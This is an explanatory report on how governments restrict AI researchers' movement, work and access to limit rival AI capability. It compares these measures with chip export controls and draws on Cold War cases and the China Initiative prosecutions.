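# Controlling AI researchers and engineers to limit AI capability

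## Why governments try to control AI researchers

Governments try to control AI researchers and engineers to hold back a rival country's AI or to protect their own. They use law or informal pressure to restrict where these people live, travel and work, and what they see on the job. For example, an American consulate may refuse a visa to a Chinese doctoral student, or a Chinese AI company may hold an engineer's passport on official advice.

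People, compute, data and algorithms are the four inputs to AI. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. Data is the text, code, images and other material that models learn from, and algorithms are the models' designs and training procedures. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy once someone has published or stolen them. Chips cannot be copied, but anyone with money and a willing seller can have them shipped. Experienced researchers and engineers cannot be copied either. They choose when to move, and they take their knowledge of the other inputs with them.

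The high pay of top AI researchers suggests that this knowledge is very valuable. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group of researchers who receive extraordinary pay but still keep moving between the leading laboratories. Much of the field's work is public, in papers and open code, so a company that pays this much presumably expects researchers to bring something the papers lack. Pay is only rough evidence, since a company may also want a competitor's secrets or the prestige of hiring someone well known.

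### What researchers know that papers leave out

Sociologists call the missing part tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and by working with others, and which is hard to write down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 study, for which they interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* distinguishes explicit knowledge, which can be passed on in a document or computer file, from tacit knowledge, which cannot be fully put into words or symbols and is passed on mainly through people.

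The early history of the atomic bomb suggests that a weapon is hard to copy without the know-how of the whole organisation that built it. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of a study by MacKenzie and Spinardi, recounts that Soviet designers then set out to copy it. They had excellent physicists and Stalin's full backing, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. Part of the delay came from making plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing know-how does not account for all of it. The British case is in some ways more telling. Several British scientists had worked on the original bomb, yet Britain's attempt to copy it took longer than the Manhattan Project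 and produced a significantly different design. Los Alamos had ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, and a few returning scientists could bring home only part of that knowledge.

Both countries did get the bomb, however. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accepted that a state willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude device fairly quickly. Their history is evidence for a delay, and the length of that delay depends on how fast the other side can relearn by trial and error.

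In AI the trials are computer runs, so relearning is faster than in weapons design but depends on the supply of chips. To make a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, researchers try out ideas in small runs, guess which gains will hold at full scale, and choose the mix of data. They then commit thousands of chips to a run that may last for months, and watch the error curve for signs of trouble. Afterwards they train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which a score rewards good answers, and someone has to design a score that the model cannot earn by cheating. A paper may report the settings that worked, but it seldom reports the abandoned runs that taught the team why they worked. Tacit knowledge in AI is most likely to lie in the judgement researchers formed on those runs.

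Part of that judgement can now be measured. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models the first fifth of 682 real training runs, along with each run's settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. A score of 0 means a forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means it was perfect. On smooth error curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On the much noisier curves of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail, which is what a laboratory would most like to know. Records of related runs cut the models' errors on smooth curves by 39 percent, so a laboratory's past experiments are useful even to a forecaster that already has textbook knowledge.

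The main comparison was between language models and statistical forecasters, so it doesn't show how either would compare with an experienced researcher. But Zhao and colleagues also trained a small open model on public logs until it matched the best language model on the smooth curves. Some know-how that only people used to have can evidently be stored in files, and where that happens, controls on people will hold back less than they used to.

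### The kinds of control

Entry controls keep people out of a country by refusing or delaying visas, or by closing certain fields of study to certain nationalities. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes a series of actual and proposed American limits on Chinese students from 2018 onwards, and visa renewals so slow that applicants could not be sure of finishing their degrees.

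An exit control is any rule or practice that a state or employer uses to stop a person from leaving the country or to require approval before they leave. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, citing Bloomberg's reporting of May 2026, describes a current example in which Chinese AI companies ask senior researchers to hand in their passports on the grounds that their work may expose them to state or commercial secrets. It is often hard to tell whether the instruction comes from the company or the government.

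Other controls leave people in their jobs but restrict what they can access. Under American law, a company can export controlled technology without sending it abroad, because showing it to a foreign person in California, for example, counts as sending it to their home country. This is known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee or asylee. Companies comply through technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may access controlled technology and under what safeguards. These plans include personnel vetting, which means checking a person's background, contacts and finances before and during access to sensitive work. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went well beyond this practice. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the department told the AI company Anthropic that two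 of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use them.

A government can also restrict whom its people work for. Since October 2022, the US-person rule for advanced chipmaking has forbidden Americans, wherever they are, to support certain Chinese chip production without a licence.

Prosecution comes after the alleged conduct and works largely by deterring others. A trial removes one person from a laboratory, but many more may give up lawful collaborations because they fear investigation or punishment. This chilling effect can occur even if the case fails in court. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the best-known American indictments of Chinese researchers did not hold up under closer investigation.

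### Three aims

Officials usually defend all of these measures as national security, a term covering aims that can conflict. One aim is to deny a rival skilled people, which succeeds only if the rival's research suffers. Another is to protect the country's own unpublished methods, source code, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A government can keep all of these secret while the rival continues to hire good people from elsewhere. A third aim, which has more to do with AI safety than with rivalry between states, is to slow the total pace of AI research, wherever it happens, so that work on making AI safe has time to catch up.

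When the United States turns away a Chinese student, American laboratories have one fewer person who might take their secrets to China, but Chinese laboratories have one more candidate to hire. Just Security raises this objection to barring foreign staff from American models, arguing that it would push the best researchers towards foreign competitors. Turning the student away also does little to slow AI worldwide, because the student will probably do AI research in either country, though perhaps with fewer chips in China. Exit controls are better at both protecting secrets and keeping talent from rivals, because a researcher who cannot leave China can neither join an American company nor tell one anything in person.

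MacKenzie and Spinardi come closest to a theory of how controlling a technology's experts could slow it worldwide. They argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, because if the designers died without teaching successors, a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again. They estimated that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. AI has far more experts, with 25,677 authors listed at the field's leading conference in 2025. For their skills to be lost, most countries would have to stop training newcomers at about the same time, so one state cannot achieve this by limiting some researchers.

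### Where leading researchers trained and where they work

How much control any one government can have over AI researchers depends on where they are. The most widely quoted counts use the method of MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo recorded where researchers with papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference worked and where they had taken their first degrees, which it used as a stand-in for country of origin. Its first edition covered the 2019 conference, and its second, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covered 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, took over the series. The successor edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), covers more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. A separate analysis by The Economist in March 2026 applied MacroPolo's method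 to 600 papers from the same conference.

| Conference | Count | First degree in China | Work in the US | Work in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | MacroPolo's first edition, as Sheehan and Zhuang restate it | 29% | 59% | 11% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo; workplaces from Sheehan and Zhuang | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Carnegie Endowment, baseline for its 2025 edition | 46% | 46% | 27% |
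| NeurIPS 2025 | The Economist | about 50% | 32% | 37% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 34% | 41% |

On current figures, more than half of these researchers took their first degree in China and 13 percent in the United States. More of them now work in China than in America. These percentages are approximate, since the two counts for 2025 differ by seven points on training. The two baselines for 2022 also differ. The share working in America has fallen since then by eight points from MacroPolo's published figure, or by twelve from Carnegie's, and taking the start from one series and the end from the other can easily misstate the trend.

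Some sources mix up the figures more seriously. Just Security credits MacroPolo with finding that 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had studied in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated researchers work in the United States. But the data in MacroPolo's last edition end in 2022. Both numbers appear on a website called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled "Version 3.0", which has no evident connection with MacroPolo or Carnegie. The site also gives 11 percent as the share of China-educated researchers who work in China. In MacroPolo's 2019 data, 11 percent was the share of *all* leading researchers who worked in China. The share of China-educated researchers who worked there was 37 percent, and the Carnegie Endowment now puts it at 69 percent.

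Another common figure, that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* examined 217 people who ranked highest by number of papers, citations or a combined index for 2010 to 2021, and checked where they were in September 2022. Fifty came from China and 14 from India. Most were late in their careers or retired, and about three quarters had been at universities while they published, so the figure is weak evidence about who trains frontier models in 2026.

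Counts of conference authors probably understate the American share of the most valuable know-how. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need conference papers for promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work in laboratories that publish little. Its evidence from inside the companies is mixed. About half the names on a leaked staff list of Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory were described as being from China. Of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution.

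Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025, so a strict American policy could drive away many researchers already in the country. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to R1, the model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek startled its rivals in January 2025, held a degree from outside China, so American limits on student visas could not have affected their training.

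### Chip controls as the standard of comparison

Instead of controlling people, governments can control chips. An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge can go to certain countries or people. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for sales to China of AI chips above set performance levels, and of the machines that make advanced chips. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including chips from the Taiwanese plants that make most of the best ones. The US government has since changed the limits several times, sometimes tightening them and sometimes allowing sales it had blocked. A developer with fewer or slower chips trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments or waits longer for results. Chips are also physical goods that officials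 can count. Three years into the controls, Sheehan and Zhuang wrote that the United States still had a major advantage in access to the most advanced chips.

Comparing a refused visa or a surrendered passport with a blocked shipment requires asking the same four questions about each: whose capability changed, by how much, for how long, and who was harmed. The capability that changed may be that of the country that imposed the control. Measuring the change requires an estimate of what would have happened without the control, because a rival's progress afterward is weak evidence of whether the control worked. Duration matters because people retrain, and a country that loses access to foreign experts may start to develop its own. The harm can also reach people the control was not aimed at. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality when the June 2026 order arrived, so it suspended both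 models for everyone, including Americans.

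## How the Cold War powers controlled their scientists

Cold War governments expelled some of the scientists whose knowledge they feared, confined others, and later paid many to do civilian work at home. Expelled scientists can go to work for the rival. Confinement prevents this, but confined scientists often do little for the home country either. Paying scientists keeps them working at home for as long as the money lasts.

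### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

Qian Xuesen, or Tsien Hsue-shen in American records, went to the United States in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket researchers. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the Army Air Forces. *China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014) recounts that he questioned the German rocket designer Wernher von Braun at the end of the Second World War. According to the Wilson Center (2024), he had decided to stay and apply for American citizenship before the immigration service opened a case against him.

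In 1950 the US government revoked Qian's security clearance, which had let him see classified information, on a charge that he belonged to the Communist Party. Qian planned to return to China, but officials arrested him, and after his release they forbade him to leave (Wang (2010), in *Transnational Science during the Cold War*). At later talks in Geneva, the American negotiator reported, China's envoy said that customs had seized Qian's baggage on suspicion that it held classified papers, that he had paid $15,000 in bail, and that he could not travel outside his home county (Johnson (1955), in *Telegram 354 from Geneva*). The government had also ordered his deportation, and for years this order and the ban on leaving were both in force.

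His was the best-known case in a wider system of exit controls. About 5,000 Chinese students and scholars were in the United States in 1949, and the State Department at first encouraged them to go home, hoping they would spread American ideas. The United States reversed this policy after China entered the Korean War. In September 1951, immigration officers in Honolulu stopped nine students from reboarding their ship to China and warned them that they could face fines of up to $5,000 or five years in prison if they tried again. The Harvard Crimson's *The Paper Curtain* (1954) describes a researcher named Huang, whose wife was ill in Hong Kong. One plan to reunite them required only that he sign a form in Montreal, but he could not leave the country even for the few hours this would take.

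The exit ban covered few people. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy's *Chinese Students in the United States, 1948-55* (1956) counts about 150 detention orders, all for people with technical skills, while the Wilson Center puts the number at roughly 175. While the orders were in force, 314 Chinese without such skills left. By the end of 1955, a few months after the last order was lifted, only 39 of those detained had left. The committee took this as a sign that many had never wanted to go. But some had probably changed their minds while they waited, since the government now let them take jobs, and the count leaves out later departures. Washington had also spent about $8 million on grants to some 3,600 stranded students and scholars. Wang estimates that about 4,000 of the 1949 group stayed in America, far more than the ban ever held, so work and money may well have kept more scientists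 out of China than the detention orders did.

Qian left as part of a diplomatic bargain. In June 1955 he wrote to a senior Chinese official asking for help, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) instructed its negotiators to use the letter as proof that the United States was still holding people. The United States wanted China to release about 40 Americans from prison. *Telegram 678 to Geneva* (Hoover, 1955), a State Department cable, shows that the US government had revoked the order against Qian, the last still in force, on 3 August. He sailed on 17 September. His departure is usually called an expulsion, but that is only partly accurate because by then he was asking to leave.

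In the popular account, the United States thereby gave China its missiles. UnHerd's *Why China is winning the weapons war* (2024) quotes the strongest version, from *The China Cloud*. That book, written by two Americans in the late 1960s, argued that without American help China's nuclear weapons and rockets "would not have been built until the late Seventies". Some later versions are false. A 1998 briefing by the US Defense Intelligence Agency accused Qian of taking Titan missile technology to China, but the first Titan development contract dates from October 1955, after he had sailed (Aftergood 2008).

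Qian's work in China was mostly persuading and organising. In February 1956 he sent the leadership a proposal for an aviation and missile industry, and that October he became director of the new missile research academy. Erickson, drawing on Iris Chang's biography, credits him with driving his staff to produce, teaching them the key theory, introducing a way of managing large projects, and setting the technical direction of the first generation of missiles. Mao Zedong and the premier, Zhou Enlai, also listened to him. A former subordinate recalled that Qian "got us the funding", and Erickson thinks he was critical in putting missiles ahead of aircraft. Wang goes further, arguing that China launched its missile programme in large part because Qian had come back.

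Kulacki and Lewis (2009), drawing on Chinese-language histories in *A Place for One's Mat*, call the American story a mythology. They accept that Qian linked the engineers to the politicians, but say he was not the principal designer of any Chinese rocket or satellite. They describe him as mainly a cheerleader, whose enthusiasm may at times have set the space programme back. When Qian died, the New York Times wrote that he had led China's rocketry "single-handedly". Lewis (2009), in *Qian Xuesen (1911-2009)*, called this grossly inaccurate.

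The Soviet Union provided the hardware. In 1956 it agreed to supply two R-1 missiles, which turned out to be copies of the German V-2, and to train 50 Chinese students. Under a larger agreement, it sent 11 of the more advanced R-2 missiles and about 100 experts in 1957 and 1958. (Erickson dates this agreement to October 1956, Kulacki and Lewis to October 1957. The later date fits better, since the Chinese asked for more only after examining the first two missiles.) Chinese factories learned to build rockets by copying the R-2, and in November 1960, less than three months after the last Soviet adviser had left, China launched its own copy, the Dongfeng-1.

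Copying had not taught the engineers how to design a missile. Their first independent missile, the Dongfeng-2, failed in March 1962 because of basic flaws in the overall design. Qian flew in to direct the investigation, but what he had learned in America could not make up for the engineers' inexperience, and the next successful launch did not come until June 1964. In October 1966 an improved version carried a live nuclear warhead about 800 kilometres. By 1961 China had more than 15,000 people working in fourteen missile factories. Much of the know-how lay in this large organisation, which had to learn from its own failures, as had happened with the Soviet copy of the American bomb.

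Erickson mentions about a hundred other Western-trained specialists who returned to China at around the same time as Qian and worked on the early space industry. By Wang's count, nine of the 23 scientists whom China honoured in 1999 for its nuclear, missile and satellite projects had returned from abroad between 1949 and 1957. *Migrating Minds* (Fu, Jiang and Lan, 2025) counts ten of them with American graduate degrees. One of the most important, the nuclear physicist Deng Jiaxian, went home in 1950, before the ban and without being expelled.

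Fu and colleagues also tested what drew people back to China, by following 1,165 Chinese scientists and engineers who earned American doctorates between 1945 and 1958. About 30 percent returned. In 1949 and 1950, an association secretly founded by Chinese Communists used newsletters, study groups and friends in the same field to urge scientists to go home. An average-sized branch near a university raised a graduate's chance of returning in a given year by about eight percentage points. The average yearly chance over the whole period was under six percent. Congressional investigations of alleged communists on campus had no detectable effect, but the estimate is rough because these were rare in the data. American suspicion pushed Qian out, but it is a poor explanation for most of the more than 1,800 students and scholars who went back from the United States between 1949 and 1958.

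So the expulsion probably sped up China's missile programme, though by much less than *The China Cloud* claimed. Mao had approved the nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, while Qian was still in California, and China would have wanted missiles to carry the bomb. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered technology because he needed Mao's political support, not because of Qian. Without Qian, the missile programme might have started later, received less money or lost out to bombers. That could have delayed China's missiles by a few years, but it is hard to see how the delay could have been more than a decade.

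The American loss began in 1950, when Qian no longer had clearance to do classified work. He produced no weapons for any country during his five years of confinement in Los Angeles. Defenders of the confinement could fairly claim that it made his knowledge of secret American projects five years older by the time he reached China. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, Chinese officials accused many of the returnees of being American agents, and Wang notes that even defence work did not always protect them.

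### Soviet emigration limits and the American reply

The Soviet Union routinely stopped its scientists from leaving the country. Nobody could leave without an exit visa, and the authorities could refuse one to anyone who had worked with state secrets. The authorities also decided what counted as a secret and for how long, and applicants had no real way to challenge them. Scientists who applied often lost their posts. Alexander Lerner, a prominent specialist in cybernetics, applied in 1971 and could not leave until 1988. The physical chemist Benjamin Levich, a corresponding member of the Academy of Sciences, waited from 1972 to 1978.

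These refusals kept experts away from Israel and the West, but they also wasted much of the work those experts could have done for the Soviet Union. Scientists who had lost their laboratories held seminars for one another in Moscow apartments to avoid falling behind. Whatever secrets Lerner knew in 1971 must have had little value by the mid-1980s. A limit of a few years would have protected most of them and wasted far less of the experts' work. But a long and unpredictable wait also frightened colleagues out of applying to leave, which may have been part of its purpose.

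In August 1972 the Soviet government decreed that emigrants with higher education had to repay the state for it. The charge came to several years' pay for many graduates, and more for holders of advanced degrees. Soviet officials argued that the state had paid for the training and was entitled to repayment. Critics called the charge a ransom and said almost nobody on a Soviet salary could pay it without help from abroad.

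The tax lasted only months in practice. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to American trade law that denied normal tariff rates and government credits to communist countries that blocked emigration or charged more than a nominal fee for it. Leonid Brezhnev, who wanted American trade, told his colleagues in March 1973 to stop collecting the tax. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union that year, more than in 1972, so the tax evidently did not stop emigration, though it may have held back the most educated.

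The amendment seems to have worked better as a threat than as a law. After it became law in January 1975, Moscow rejected the trade agreement it had signed with Washington, and Jewish emigration for the year fell to about 13,000. Emigration then rose to about 51,000 in 1979 and dropped below 1,000 in 1984, with the law in force throughout. It followed relations between the two powers more closely than the tariff. Jackson's supporters would reply that the prospect of a presidential waiver gave Moscow a reason to let people go in the good years, and the totals alone are not enough to tell whether they are right.

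Many of the scientists the Soviet Union had kept from leaving emigrated once the limits ended. In a 2012 study, the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that more than a thousand mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet collapse, and that a large share of them settled in the United States. Confinement had kept their skills from the West for decades, but it worked only as long as it continued without a break.

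### Paying weapons scientists after the Soviet collapse

The Soviet collapse left tens of thousands of weapons scientists with tiny salaries that often arrived months late. Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. The fear had some basis. In late 1992, Russian officers at a Moscow airport stopped a group of missile specialists about to fly to North Korea with their families.

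The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in November 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian projects, the donor governments chose which to fund, and the centre paid much of the money directly to the scientists, free of Russian tax. Most scientists stayed at their old institutes and worked on the grants part-time. Over about two decades, the centre spent more than $800 million on roughly 2,700 projects involving over 70,000 scientists and engineers. That total was small compared with the cost of a single weapons programme, and came to little more than $11,000 per person, including equipment and overheads.

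The number of grants does not show whether anyone would otherwise have gone to Iran. The best evidence on that is *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), for which Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20 percent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less willing to do so, while Russian grants made no such difference.

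Only Western money had this effect, perhaps because Western grants paid better, or because recipients valued the foreign colleagues who came with the grants and feared losing both the money and the contact. The scientists who won Western grants may also have been more attached to the West already, since the grants were not assigned at random. Ball and Gerber compared similar scientists statistically, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Telling an interviewer that you would consider a job is also different from taking one. Few weapons scientists are known to have moved to such countries, but family, language and continuing Russian travel controls also kept people at home.

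The grants had a drawback that confinement does not. They helped to keep weapons institutes open and their teams together, and because most recipients worked on grant projects part-time, the donors could not be sure what they did the rest of the week. The West was paying to stop knowledge from spreading to new countries and accepted that Russia would keep its own capability. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw from the centre and did so in 2015, when the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. By then the Russian state was again paying its weapons laboratories properly.

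## The China Initiative prosecutions, 2018 to 2022

In the 1950s the US government used immigration orders to keep Qian Xuesen and other Chinese scientists in the country. In 2018 it turned to criminal law. On 1 November Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against the theft of American technology for China's benefit. Prosecutors convicted a Chinese intelligence officer and several people who stole technology from companies. They also charged a number of professors over Chinese posts and funding missing from their grant paperwork, and many of those cases failed.

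### What the Justice Department set out to do

The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session’s China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) lists ten goals. The first was to identify important trade-secret cases and give them enough investigators. The second was to develop an enforcement strategy for "non-traditional collectors", people who are not professional spies but gather technology for a foreign government. The fact sheet's examples are researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry. Other goals concerned unregistered foreign agents, bribery by Chinese companies, foreign investment and telecoms supply chains. John Demers, the head of the department's National Security Division, led the programme with a senior FBI official and five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in their districts.

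Sessions told prosecutors to focus on China, which they had already been doing for some years, but gave them no new crimes to charge. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, an analysis of federal court records, classified defendants by name and found that people of Chinese descent made up 17 percent of those charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2009, and 52 percent after that. *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, draws on 253 cases up to 2021 and reports that the trend accelerated during the first Trump administration. Either more theft or more searching for it could produce such a rise.

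Some of the investigations were careless. Gorski and Toomey (2021), two civil liberties lawyers, describe the case of Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist whom the government accused in 2015 of sharing information about a sensitive device called a pocket heater. The plans Xi had sent to colleagues in China were for something else, and prosecutors dropped the case within months.

### From trade secrets to grant forms

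The Economic Espionage Act covers two crimes. Economic espionage is stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, while theft of trade secrets doesn't require any link to a foreign government. For both, prosecutors must prove that the information was secret and that the defendant knowingly took it. This is hard to prove in cases involving university laboratories, where researchers intend to publish most of their work.

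An undisclosed job is much easier to find. China's talent programmes, the best known being the Thousand Talents Plan, offered scientists abroad money, titles and laboratories in return for work in China. Joining one was not necessarily illegal, as ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ’s China Initiative* points out, but American funding agencies asked applicants about their other posts and grants. Investigators could compare a grant application with a contract in the applicant's email, and prosecutors could charge any omission as a false statement or as wire fraud (obtaining money by deceit over electronic communications). They still had to prove that the scientist meant to deceive and that the omission mattered to the agency.

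The department never defined what made something a China Initiative case, so the fullest count comes from journalists. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao built a database from press releases and court records for MIT Technology Review's *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), and found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, including companies. Only 19 of the cases, a quarter, included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 were about what officials call research integrity, mostly undisclosed Chinese ties. These rose from none in 2018 to 16 of the 31 new cases in 2020.

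Of the 148 people in the database, 130 (88 percent) were of Chinese heritage. That share does not prove bias by itself, because Chinese talent programmes mainly sought to recruit scientists born in China. But it does mean that any weak cases fell almost entirely on people of Chinese heritage.

The cases of 53 of the 148 defendants had finished. Forty of those 53, about three quarters, had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, often on lesser charges than the original ones. Critics often put the conviction rate at about a quarter, which is unfair to the prosecutors because it counts the 95 people who still faced charges, 71 of whom were abroad or otherwise out of reach. The record was poor even on the fairer measure, since federal prosecutors normally convict more than nine in ten of the people they charge. Two days after the journalists asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from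 its public list and added some others.

Andrew Lelling, one of the programme's leaders, came to share part of this criticism. As US attorney in Massachusetts, he had been in the founding group and had brought two of the programme's most famous cases. In December 2021, after leaving office, he wrote that the programme had "drifted" and that the department should shut down parts of it.

### Chen, Hu and Tao

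Anming Hu, a nanotechnology specialist at the University of Tennessee, was the first professor in the programme to go to trial. In February 2020 prosecutors charged him with fraud and false statements, accusing him of hiding a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology from NASA, which a 2011 law bars from funding joint work with China. At the trial in June 2021 the lead FBI agent admitted that he had wrongly told the university that Hu was working for the Chinese military. Agents had also followed Hu and his son for nearly two years. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September the judge acquitted Hu on every count because the government had not shown that he meant to deceive NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university later gave him his job back.

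Gang Chen is a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on heat transfer. AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn* recounts how agents arrested him at home on 14 January 2021, in front of his wife and daughter. Prosecutors alleged that he had hidden Chinese ties from the US Department of Energy. They also emphasized a large Chinese grant, which MIT's president said had gone to the university, not to Chen. The Wire China contrasts the immediate outrage at this arrest with the quieter response to earlier ones. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022, after Energy Department officials told them that the department's forms had not required the disclosures at the time.

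The longest case was that of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, who in August 2019 became the first professor charged under the programme. Prosecutors said he had defrauded the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation by concealing a post at Fuzhou University from his employer. The investigation began with accusations from a visiting scholar who had fallen out with Tao and demanded money from him. In April 2022 a jury convicted him on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions that September because the agencies had lost nothing, and in January 2023 sentenced him to time served. In July 2024 an appeals court reversed the remaining conviction by two votes to one. Tao had made the statement on a form for his own university, and the majority found no evidence that it could have affected a funding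 decision.

Prosecutors did not charge any of the three with passing a secret to China. Before Tao's case ended, Gorski and Toomey argued that the government was treating employment and administrative matters as crimes. The courts' reasoning in the Hu and Tao cases came close to that view. The cases could hardly have protected much American technology, because nobody proved that any was leaking. If the cases denied China anything, it was future collaboration with these scientists and with others who saw what happened to them.

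### The convictions that held

The prosecutors did better where they had evidence of theft. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, recruited experts from Western aviation companies and tried to obtain General Electric's designs for composite fan blades. American agents lured him to Belgium, which extradited him in October 2018. A jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, stole formulas for the coatings inside drink cans to set up a company in China with government support. The trial judge first sentenced her to 14 years. In 2023 an appeals court upheld her convictions but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence.

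A few of the academic cases also ended in convictions. Song Guo Zheng, a medical researcher at Ohio State University, admitted lying about his Chinese ties to obtain about $4 million in federal grants, and received 37 months in prison. The programme's most prominent academic conviction was that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist and leading American nanoscientist who is not of Chinese descent. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to investigators about the Thousand Talents Plan and hiding income from a university in Wuhan. He served two days in jail and six months of home confinement, and in 2025 he took a full-time post at a graduate school in Shenzhen.

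ASBMB reports that by November 2020, two years into the programme, the department had obtained convictions in only three cases involving academics. Lieber and several others were convicted later. In general, cases about stolen company secrets led to long sentences, while cases about disclosure led to short sentences or none.

### The government's case, and why the programme ended

Officials had reasons for treating China differently. According to a Justice Department page preserved by the USC US-China Institute, about 80 percent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 percent of its trade-secret cases had some link to China. In January 2022, FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau had over 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology and was opening a new one about every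 12 hours. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) still cites these figures. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), published by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that hacking, theft by insiders and research collaboration are parts of one Chinese system for acquiring technology.

The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The share of prosecutions that involve China depends partly on where prosecutors search, and an open investigation may find nothing. But the convictions of Xu and You show that the threat was real, and secrecy hides some of the FBI's successes. Defenders can also argue that a successful deterrent produces few cases, since scientists who gave up a talent-programme contract after reading about Lieber would not appear in any count of convictions.

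Matthew Olsen, Demers's successor, announced the end of the programme on 23 February 2022, after a review of about three months. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions. But he said that grouping the cases under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also said that prosecutions over research grants could create a "chilling atmosphere" for scientists. In future his division would supervise such cases itself and check whether the omission was intentional, whether it mattered, and whether the case had a link to national or economic security. Scientists who corrected their earlier disclosures could usually expect to avoid prosecution.

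Olsen continued the espionage work under a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. A law firm's note to clients, *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement* (Kwok, 2022), therefore told companies to expect more China cases. Pending academic cases also continued, and Tao's trial opened the following month. In the conservative Michigan Star, *DOJ Kills the China Initiative, Kowtowing to a Chinese-American Group* accused Olsen of giving in to activists just after Lieber's conviction and a run of other successes.

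Prosecutors could still pursue theft after the change of strategy. In 2024, two years after the programme closed, they charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who had taken AI secrets.

### The NIH investigations

Most of the pressure on scientists came from outside the courts. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, warned thousands of institutions about undisclosed foreign ties. It then wrote to universities asking them to investigate individual scientists. Universities that did too little risked losing grants, and scientists had far weaker protections in these inquiries than in a trial.

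*China Initiative Still Haunted*, a data project on these investigations, reports that the NIH received 651 allegations and that cases peaked in 2019. In *Pall of suspicion*, a report for *Science*, Jeffrey Mervis (2023) found that the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. About four in five identified as Asian. In most cases, universities had confirmed at least some of the NIH's suspicions, but they often found an undisclosed post or grant and seldom found theft. Far more scientists lost their jobs through these NIH investigations than through the academic prosecutions.

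### What researchers have measured

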